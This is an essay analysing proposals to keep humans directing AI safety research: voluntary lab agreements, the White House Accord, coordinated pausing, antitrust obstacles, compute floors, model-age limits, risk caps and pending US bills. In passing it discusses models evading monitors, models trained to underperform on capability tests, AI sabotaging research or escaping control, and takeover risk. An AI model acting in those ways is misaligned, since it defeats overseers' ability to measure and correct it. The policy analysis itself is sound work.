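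Political pressure for caution may grow in 2027. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, the L.A. Times reported, and former President Obama has urged them to present a plan for AI safety. California is already suing OpenAI over alleged safety failures. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed to "some joint guardrails" but gave no details.

Some of the pressure on Washington comes from inside the labs. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. The employees asked for tools for slowing down but didn't specify when to use them. An international effort could also address Johnson's concern about China, which limits on American labs alone would not.

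## Could labs agree with each other to keep humans in charge?

Frontier labs could try to agree that they will all keep people in charge of their safety research. If every one of them did, none would fall far behind the others as a result. The agreement would have to settle which decisions require a person, which models may do research, who checks compliance, what happens to a lab that breaks the agreement, and what members may do if a lab outside it pulls ahead.

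### Writing the terms

Anthropic raised the possibility of a joint pause in June 2026 and wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). A promise to keep humans in charge of safety research applies all the time, so it depends less on triggers and more on how precisely the labs describe the decisions it covers.

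If labs agreed only that people would make the "important" safety decisions, each lab could decide that very few were important. A better agreement would list events that leave a record, such as the start of a large training run or the first use of a new model in research. Before each event, a named employee would have to explain the safety evidence to someone independent, rather than just sign off.

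The labs would also need a rule about new models. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model for capabilities research is an obvious starting point, but it exempts safety research. If the labs copied it unchanged, they could use a barely studied model in its first two weeks to produce the safety findings that people were supposed to judge.

Rival labs have the expertise to check each other, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. But scrutiny between labs was among the least popular proposals in a 2023 survey of 51 experts, even though more of them agreed with it than disagreed. An outside assessor is a more likely choice.

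The penalty for cheating, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, has to exceed what a lab gains by cheating. Suppose automating its safety research would bring a lab of Anthropic's size 5% more revenue in a quarter, or about $850 million. If the lab had a one in four chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be more than $3.4 billion.

The hardest term to write covers labs outside the agreement. Automatically releasing members from their commitments whenever an outside lab automates safety research would defeat the agreement. Members could instead let an independent body judge whether that lab was really ahead. If it was, they could reduce in stages the number of decisions that need human approval.

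### What lab leaders have proposed

Some of the people who could negotiate such terms signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter asking the US government for pacing tools, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They promised nothing on behalf of their companies, but John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

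In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. The 2026 letter may help a little, since leaders at several labs now know that their counterparts also want a way to slow down.

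Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for labs to improve their models more slowly. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a lab. Labs in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how labs might coordinate. For example, a model that could break into software on its own at a certain success rate would need particular alignment certifications before its developer could continue training or deploy it. Labs might also restrict the computing power they use for training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

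The limit on using AI to improve AI comes closest to keeping humans in charge, because it would restrict which systems do research. But it might cover only capabilities research, which would leave AI free to choose, carry out and judge all the safety work. The certification idea may be easier to adapt. Labs could agree that a model isn't certified until the people responsible for its safety research have shown that they understand it.

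The lab leaders who endorsed Amodei's plan may have had different things in mind. Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. An agreement on Musk's terms would not change how labs use AI internally.

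OpenAI's Pachocki has called for shared triggers, which are findings that every lab would respond to, such as evidence that a model can evade its monitors. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on limits and common standards. Labs could agree that humans will direct research once a trigger is met, or require this in their common standards, but a trigger or a limit on capabilities doesn't by itself put a person in charge of research.

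OpenAI has also proposed using perplexity, measured after pre-training, to track the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. If the model gives the *N* pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*)

Labs could agree on how fast their models' perplexity may fall. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what text comes next, and better models have lower perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. An outside assessor could measure perplexity on text the labs had never seen, after adjusting for the different ways models divide text into pieces.

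Perplexity is much easier to measure than whether people understand a lab's research, but it wouldn't capture improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. It also doesn't show whether people or AI designed a model, so a lab could fully automate its research and stay within the limit.

A limit on pace could still indirectly help keep people in charge of safety research. In the earlier example of gating, the safety work for each model takes three months when automated and six when people direct it. If an agreement allowed each lab one new model every six months, a lab that removed its people wouldn't release models any faster. It would lose its main competitive reason to remove them, though it might still do so to save money, or to spend the extra three months improving its models in ways the limit didn't count.

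### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The two-page document is voluntary and adds no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

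The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator will assess them. A committee of independent directors will receive reports from all these groups and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies will also meet to set standards, and the accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

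On 3 December, government officials met the companies and set dates, according to the broadcaster CNA:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

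These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. They don't show how good the auditor is or what the minimum standards contain, and the companies only have to "aim" for the board meeting.

The Accord doesn't require human direction of research. A lab could let AI do all of its safety research, hire an auditor to confirm that its monitoring worked, and comply with all four layers. None of the three main texts would prevent this:

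| Term | *Pacing the Frontier* | Amodei's September essay | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research decisions that wait for a person | None | None | None |
| Which models may do research | Not covered | Possible limits on using AI to improve AI | Not covered |
| Who checks | Not covered | Embedded evaluators | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
| What happens on breach | Not covered | Evaluators report incidents | No penalty |
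| What happens if an outsider pulls ahead | Not covered | Regulation for unwilling American labs, chip controls for China | Not covered |

The Accord is still the most useful of the three to build on, because the companies have already agreed to appoint people who could check a further promise. When the companies write their minimum standards in January, they could require a named employee to be able to explain the evidence behind each major safety decision. The auditor could test this and report failures to the board committee. The requirement would add little to the text of the standards, but a lab that had automated most of its safety research might find it very difficult to meet.

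### Pausing together

The Accord doesn't explain what labs should do when an auditor finds something wrong. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a procedure for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon. An evaluator tests each frontier model. If one fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and pauses work on similar models. Other developers are told and pause similar work. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only once the models meet a safety threshold.

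During a pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether developers should stop doing the research itself, a question that matters a lot now that AI does so much of that work. They warn that if labs keep improving their algorithms during a pause, capabilities could jump when it ends.

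They describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who tests the models | Who enforces the pause | Who lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
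| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing the easiest version to introduce but the least desirable, because a developer can ignore public pressure when enough money is at stake. In the long run they want the law to require pausing. Until then they favour the mutual auditor, who would apply the same tests to every developer and be less biased than a developer testing its own model. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could require its members to promise to pause. Its members now include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

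Labs could adapt the scheme to keep humans in charge by auditing whether staff understand the safety research instead of testing the model. If the people responsible for a safety finding couldn't explain it, the lab would have to stop using it until they could, and delay any training run that depended on it.

But it would make little sense for the other labs to pause as well. If one lab's staff don't understand their work, that is little evidence about the staff at another lab, whereas if one lab's model is dangerous, similar models elsewhere probably are too. The labs would therefore follow the same rule but pause separately. A joint pause would make sense only if the audit exposed a flaw in a method that several labs relied on, such as a shared test for deception.

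Separate pauses would also reduce two kinds of cheating. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and that with several auditors a trailing developer might do the same to catch up. Neither tactic would work if a failed audit stopped only the lab that failed. Each lab would also have a strong reason to make sure its staff understood their research.

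The mutual auditor would have a harder job, though, because it would have to judge whether researchers understand their experiments. That is more subjective than whether a model can complete a hacking task, so labs would probably dispute the results more often. Developers may also hesitate to give one organisation so much power, especially if its judgments are subjective.

A contract might not stop a determined lab either. Courts often can't force a company to keep its promise and can only make it pay for breaking it. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue and asking cloud companies to cut off computing power to a developer that trains models during a pause. The cutoff would work less well against a lab that owns its data centers.

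### Why a safety agreement may be illegal

American competition law could prevent labs from signing a binding agreement. The main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. A court would first ask whether the labs had agreed at all. A lab that slows down on its own hasn't agreed with anyone, even if it hopes others will follow.

OpenAI promises in its charter that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it. That consent might turn OpenAI's decision into an illegal agreement between the two labs to limit what they produce.

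If there is an agreement, the next question is whether it restrains trade. When oil companies agree to pump less oil, customers have less to buy and prices rise. Labs that agree to develop models more slowly also limit their output, though perhaps with a much better motive, so customers wait longer for better models and have fewer to choose from.

The court then chooses how to judge the agreement. Under the rule of reason, it weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements are illegal per se, which means the court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output usually fall into this group. Holland & Knight expects that no safety argument would save an agreement that a court treated as illegal per se.

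Courts sometimes make exceptions. Sports teams have to agree on the rules of a game before they can sell tickets to it, so the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to college football's restrictions in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*. Labs would struggle to make the same argument, since they already sell models without any agreement to slow down.

Even the rule of reason might not help them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers couldn't argue that it was too dangerous in their profession. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to labs, because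 an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them, but he doubts that a lab's lawyers would want to spend years testing this.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private companies could all sue labs that made such an agreement, and successful private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. A friendly administration in Washington therefore couldn't rule out a lawsuit. The European Union has a similar ban on agreements that restrict competition.

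The antitrust risk varies between the four versions of coordinated pausing. Felstead sees little risk in voluntary pausing and none in pausing that the law requires, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. A pausing agreement is the riskiest. A mutual auditor is easier to defend, particularly if its tests are objective, but if one lab failed a test, another lab's output would still fall.

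An agreement to keep humans in charge may carry less antitrust risk than an agreement to pause. Holland & Knight distinguishes between labs that jointly promise to slow down and labs that jointly invest in safety research but set their own timetables. A shared rule that people must understand safety evidence looks more like a quality standard than a limit on output, and if each lab paused only its own work, a failed audit at one lab wouldn't stop work at another. But a plaintiff could argue that the labs knew the rule would delay their models and adopted it partly for that reason. That argument would be stronger if the agreement set a common waiting period for new models.

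Felstead explains that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, are also evidence that an illegal agreement exists. Keeping the agreement vague doesn't solve this problem, because a promise loose enough to be legally safe might not change what any lab does.

### Safe harbours

Lawyers have proposed several ways to protect safety agreements from antitrust claims. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge many joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. It would probably cover labs designing a good comprehension audit together. But it excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, time-limited and open to review. A permanent promise to keep people in charge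 would count as time-limited only if the labs renewed it regularly.

Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information and assistance on risks from frontier models. The exemption would let a lab warn its rivals that a widely used safety test was unreliable, but it might not cover an agreement to delay training.

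The Justice Department and the FTC could act faster than Congress. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into new ones. The old guidelines had "safety zones", including one for companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, a limit the leading labs would almost certainly exceed. New guidelines could promise to judge certain safety agreements under the rule of reason, although private plaintiffs could still sue.

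Labs could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific agreement before they sign it. This seems the most practical first step, because it doesn't need a new law and the labs would have to write down exact terms. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei acknowledges the legal problem and suggests government mediation or antitrust waivers as possible solutions. The Accord doesn't contain a waiver, and since it creates no new law, Trump's signature presumably doesn't protect the companies if their meetings on standards lead to an agreement to slow down.

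### Who gains from an agreement?

Antitrust law is strict partly because companies often have good excuses for limiting competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect Anthropic and other large labs from newcomers, who could less easily afford to follow the extra rules. It also questions the independence of the likely evaluators. METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

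The worry about newcomers is reasonable, since a lab with twenty researchers can spare fewer people for audits than one with two thousand. The agreement could mostly avoid this problem by applying only to labs with models near the frontier. It should also leave out prices, customers and release dates. If the labs wanted to include any of those, it would be fair to suspect they had aims besides safety. Doubts about evaluators are a reason to have someone other than the labs choose and pay them.

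In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Amodei partly agrees with the objection and, as thezvi notes, wrote in his second essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

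A lab can support a good agreement for selfish reasons. The more serious problem is that any deal that keeps labs in their current positions benefits the leader more than its rivals, so the rivals have less reason to sign. The leader might have to offer them something, such as its best safety methods or access to its monitoring tools. Being willing to do so would also be better evidence of its motives than an essay.

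### Labs that don't sign

Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The Accord covers only American companies and leaves out some of them, including Schulman's Thinking Machines. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. Chinese labs are therefore unlikely to join an agreement that American labs wrote without them.

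In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought that fears of China catching up were exaggerated. They expected that pauses would be short, that chip controls would hold China back, and that Chinese companies would have less incentive to build frontier models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. Chinese labs have since built models that Amodei puts only six to twelve months behind American ones, so the argument about incentives now looks weak. The argument about short pauses doesn't apply to an agreement to keep humans in charge, which would slow its members for as long as it lasted.

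Verification would be harder too. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express compares Amodei's idea of an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement with Cold War arms treaties. Satellites could count missiles, but a data center training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. An outside observer also couldn't tell whether a person had understood the research, so only someone inside the lab could check.

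A smaller agreement might still be worth having. Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, an agreement between just those two could remove much of the pressure they put on each other. If human direction slowed them to 90% of the other labs' speed, a three-month lead would last between 7.5 and 30 months by the earlier arithmetic, depending on how much automation sped up the other labs.

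The labs that agreed would then have to bring in the labs catching up, and some of those might refuse. The American Conservative quotes Amodei as saying that regulation is the most effective way to pace American labs because it also covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily.

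## Could regulation require human direction?

A law could require people to direct safety research at every frontier lab in a country, including labs that would never sign an agreement, and it would avoid the antitrust risk of an agreement. The main laws on frontier AI don't require this, but a draft bill released in Congress in early December 2026 would let a federal agency do so.

### The law today

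California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally, and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those internal risks. They must also report serious safety incidents, and they can't punish employees for reporting catastrophic risks. A lab could comply while AI did all of its safety research, as long as the lab described the risks and how it managed them.

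New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois also passed a frontier safety bill this year (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In July, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have replaced all three states' frontier safety laws with federal rules (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). It would have done so by barring states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). That list is a fair guide to what the state laws cover, and it doesn't include who directs the research.

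The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from development. However, the Act generally exempts research on a model before its developer puts it on the market, so these duties may not apply to a model that a lab keeps for its own research.

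### Floors on computing power

In August 2026, AI Futures Project published several proposals for slowing automated research by law. The simplest is a pause in which labs must use all their compute to serve customers. The group sees this as a stopgap. A lab that expected the pause could generate training data in advance, and its researchers could still find ways to make existing models cheaper to run.

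A more lasting version would require a lab to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. Neither minimum determines who directs the research, but the 70% minimum would make human direction less of a competitive disadvantage. In the earlier example of a lab that spends 40% of the original working time waiting for experiments, a rival that also automates the human work is 22% faster. If the 70% minimum halved the compute available for experiments and doubled the waiting time, both labs would slow down and the rival's advantage would fall to 11%.

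The second floor might have the opposite effect. After customers received their 70% of compute, safety would take up five sixths of what was left for research, compared with about 6% in the week that Anthropic sampled. No lab could expand its safety staff that quickly, and the easiest way to use so much compute is to run more agents. There would be far more safety research, but people would probably direct a smaller share of it. Publication would at least let outsiders examine results that the lab's own staff had no time to read.

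The group would also use publication to enforce the safety floor. It doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capabilities research, since most projects mix the two. If labs had to publish the code and results, a lab that used its safety compute for capabilities research would fund the work alone and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors could approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture.

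Labs might keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less relevant to their real models. AI Futures Project would therefore start with a floor of 5% and raise it only when the rules seemed to produce safety progress without much capabilities progress. When it modelled the full 25%, it assumed that the safety work would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, doubling the capabilities share.

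A lab could get around the customer floor by selling compute to an outside firm that generates training data and sells the data back. It could also train on records of what customers do. The group would ban both practices. It would also give auditors extensive internal access to check that the compute was really serving customers. The group thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

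Regulators would adjust the floors by measuring how capable the models were, including unreleased ones. That would tempt labs to train models to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project expects that auditors could catch this by training the models on research tasks to see what the models can really do, and by having AI review the lab's work for signs that it trained them to do badly.

### Older models for research

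A different rule would allow AI research to be done or assisted only by models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This is closer to requiring human direction, because people are harder to replace when the available AI is worse. In April 2026, the rule would have limited Anthropic to models that had finished training by July 2025. All of these predate the November 2025 model, which beat the researcher's choice only about half the time in Anthropic's next-step test.

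The rule gets stricter as progress speeds up. At Anthropic's earlier rate of 15.5 points a year on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a nine-month-old model is about 12 points behind the newest one, and at 28.8 points a year it is about 22 points behind. AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, since people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development can accept the rule without expecting it to slow labs down much. Under the rule, the public would also usually get a model before the lab could use it for research, and it would take longer before AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

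But the rule only postpones full automation. A model good enough to replace the researchers could legally do so nine months later, even if no one had used the time to study it.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to inspect what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group thinks this is feasible with some practice. It would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Labs that kept updating an old model could also dispute when its training had finished.

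The exemption for safety research is awkward for anyone who wants people to direct that research. A lab could let its newest and least understood model choose, carry out and judge safety experiments, while capabilities researchers had to use an older one. But removing the exemption would mean that safety researchers had to use older models to study new ones. A narrower exemption might work better, if it let researchers run any experiment on the new model but didn't let them use it to judge the results.

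Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, would impose a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. He described it as a speed limit to make sure "humans stay in the loop of AI development", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The wait would give people time to understand a new model but wouldn't require them to do so. The outline would also require risk assessments before a lab trains an advanced model or uses it internally. These could do more to keep humans in charge if a person had to be able to defend them.

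### A cap on risk

AI Futures Project most favors limiting the risk each company poses, if governments can do it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require the company to stay below a threshold, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The group gives an example of how the 1% figure could arise. Suppose that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming the best human experts at virtually everything, and that the chance of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75%. Suppose also that careful regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this works out to roughly 1% per company per month.

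A monthly cap on risk does not limit the total risk, which grows the longer the dangerous period lasts. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, their combined risk passes 40% after 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the cap would have to be about 0.57% to keep the total at 40%. Going more slowly reduces the total risk only if the monthly risk falls by a larger factor than the time increases.

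The group admits that 1% is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But even 1% might be hard to achieve. To achieve it, a company might need plans for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected, and a named person with the power to withdraw a model that misbehaves.

The cap is the only one of the four mechanisms that could reward human direction itself. If assessors believed that a lab was safer when people understood its safety research, the lab could earn permission to move faster by keeping people in charge. But assessors who trusted automated safety research would give the same permission to a lab that had removed people from it. The cap therefore rewards human direction only if the evidence supports it. That seems right in principle, but there currently isn't much evidence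 either way.

Companies would also lobby the assessors, and bias would be hard to prove because the estimates are partly a matter of judgment. A government could use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is a serious objection after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Floors on compute are harder to abuse because they apply to every lab equally and anyone with access to the records can check them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a broader version of the complaint about Amodei's outline. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that the outline gave officials a kill switch without explaining how to keep them trustworthy.

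### Preparing before slowing down

IFP takes the risks of automated research seriously but would rather prepare for a slowdown than start one. Its August report found the evidence mixed. METR's simple forecast was that AI would be doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but Epoch AI's measurements still showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. METR's later study of Anthropic, which estimated a doubling, strengthens the case for acting, though the estimate is very uncertain.

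The report says that automating research could be dangerous because it could reduce human oversight and bring forward risks that would otherwise come later. But slowing down would make people wait longer for new medicines and economic growth. IFP also worries that if the government does nothing until something goes wrong, a frightened public will demand crude measures such as a ban on data centers.

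IFP therefore wants near-term policies to meet five criteria:

1. They address only serious and irreversible harms.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. They do some good even if automated research never becomes dangerous.
4. They don't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. They don't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

A law requiring people to direct safety research does fairly well on these criteria. It wouldn't affect existing products. If AI turned out to be a poor researcher, the law would burden labs little, because they would need people anyway. It would protect a careful American lab from careless American rivals, but not from foreign ones. The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because a regulator could interpret a phrase like "human direction" strictly for one lab and leniently for another.

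Under IFP's version of pacing, the government would identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff into serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. AI Futures Project's floors would shift resources toward much the same work. The two groups disagree mainly about when to act and whether to compel labs. Even these differences are modest, because AI Futures Project also wants trials first, including one that reserves 5–20% of compute for safety.

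If a rule takes effect at a threshold, somebody has to decide when a lab has crossed it. People can argue at length over a number, as they did over Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2. IFP doesn't name its thresholds, and it asks how much time policymakers would have if progress stayed exponential. Much of its plan is meant to give them more time. It wants companies to disclose more about automation, and it wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. CAISI would also write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. These measures wouldn't keep people in charge, but a regulator would need the information they produce to enforce a rule that did.

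### Bills before Congress

Three serious frontier AI bills are now in circulation, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ greatly in how far they reach into a lab's research, as do two narrower bills:

| Bill | Models used only inside the lab | Human direction of research |
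|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators test them before use | CAISI could require set levels of human oversight |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | New disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement | No binding standard |
| MONITOR Act | A licence is needed for release | No direct rule |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not covered | No rule |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Covered if the lab volunteers for testing | Evaluators could ask how much work had no human review |

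The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring human direction. It would let CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI might choose not to use this power, though, and it would have to decide what "meaningful" meant. If it required only a signature, people could approve research without understanding it and still comply.

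Timing is another problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the bill became law on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

The revised FRONTIER Act would require labs to disclose information about recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the original sponsors, released a summary on 19 November, but the text of the bill still had not been released a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

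If the final text defines recursive self-improvement by how little people are involved, a lab could avoid the extra audits by keeping people involved. This would usefully reward human direction if regulators checked that those people understood the work, but without that check it would encourage labs to add nominal reviewers. Often only employees would know whether the reviewers were nominal. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the July version for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

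Under the July version, a company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). In the earlier example, a lab of Anthropic's size gained $850 million a quarter by secretly automating its safety research. Fines of $10 million a day for the whole quarter would total about $920 million, slightly more than the gain, but only if the regulator caught the lab on the first day. The AI Kill Switch Act's ordinary penalty of up to $2 million a day would total less than 25% of the gain.

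That bill also shows how easily a law can fail to cover what happens inside a lab. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the attack began during a test of an unreleased model.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act directly addresses internal research. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, CAISI would track how well AI can do research by itself and could ask labs to estimate how much work they completed without human review. Labs could decline, but if several answered, regulators would have a baseline for deciding how much human review to require. No one outside the labs has that baseline now.

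Some members of Congress want bans. Rep. Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026), in *Civilizational extinction risk*. Rep. Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently. A ban on self-improving AI would stop a lab from fully automating the work on its next model, but the law would have to define how much AI involvement counts as self-improvement. A broad definition would outlaw current practice, since AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, while a narrow one might apply only after people had lost control.

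Anthropic's draft bill, which it shared with Congress before Amodei published his outline, is much weaker than the outline. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly injure over 50 people, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If a lab's staff no longer understood its safety research, the government couldn't block the lab's model until such harm seemed close.

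None of these bills is close to becoming law. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that mainly required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The administration has since backed outside auditors in the White House Accord, so it may now accept more than it did then. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

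A state could require human direction before Congress acts, and it could keep that rule if any of the three main federal bills passed, because none of them would override stronger state laws. But a lab might respond by moving some research elsewhere, and a single state has few people who can judge whether a lab is complying.

### The border problem

An American law would leave Chinese labs free to automate. AI Futures Project replies that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, since its estimates imply that roughly half of China's speed comes from copying American labs.

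The same reasoning applies to a partial slowdown. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead and a human-direction law slows its labs by 20%. If China's pace didn't change, the lead would last 30 months. If half of China's speed depends on copying, China would slow by 10% and the lead would last 60 months. But if Chinese labs then automated fully and became 50% faster, the lead would last about 11 months. The argument from copying is therefore strongest while Chinese labs depend on American research, and automation might end that dependence.

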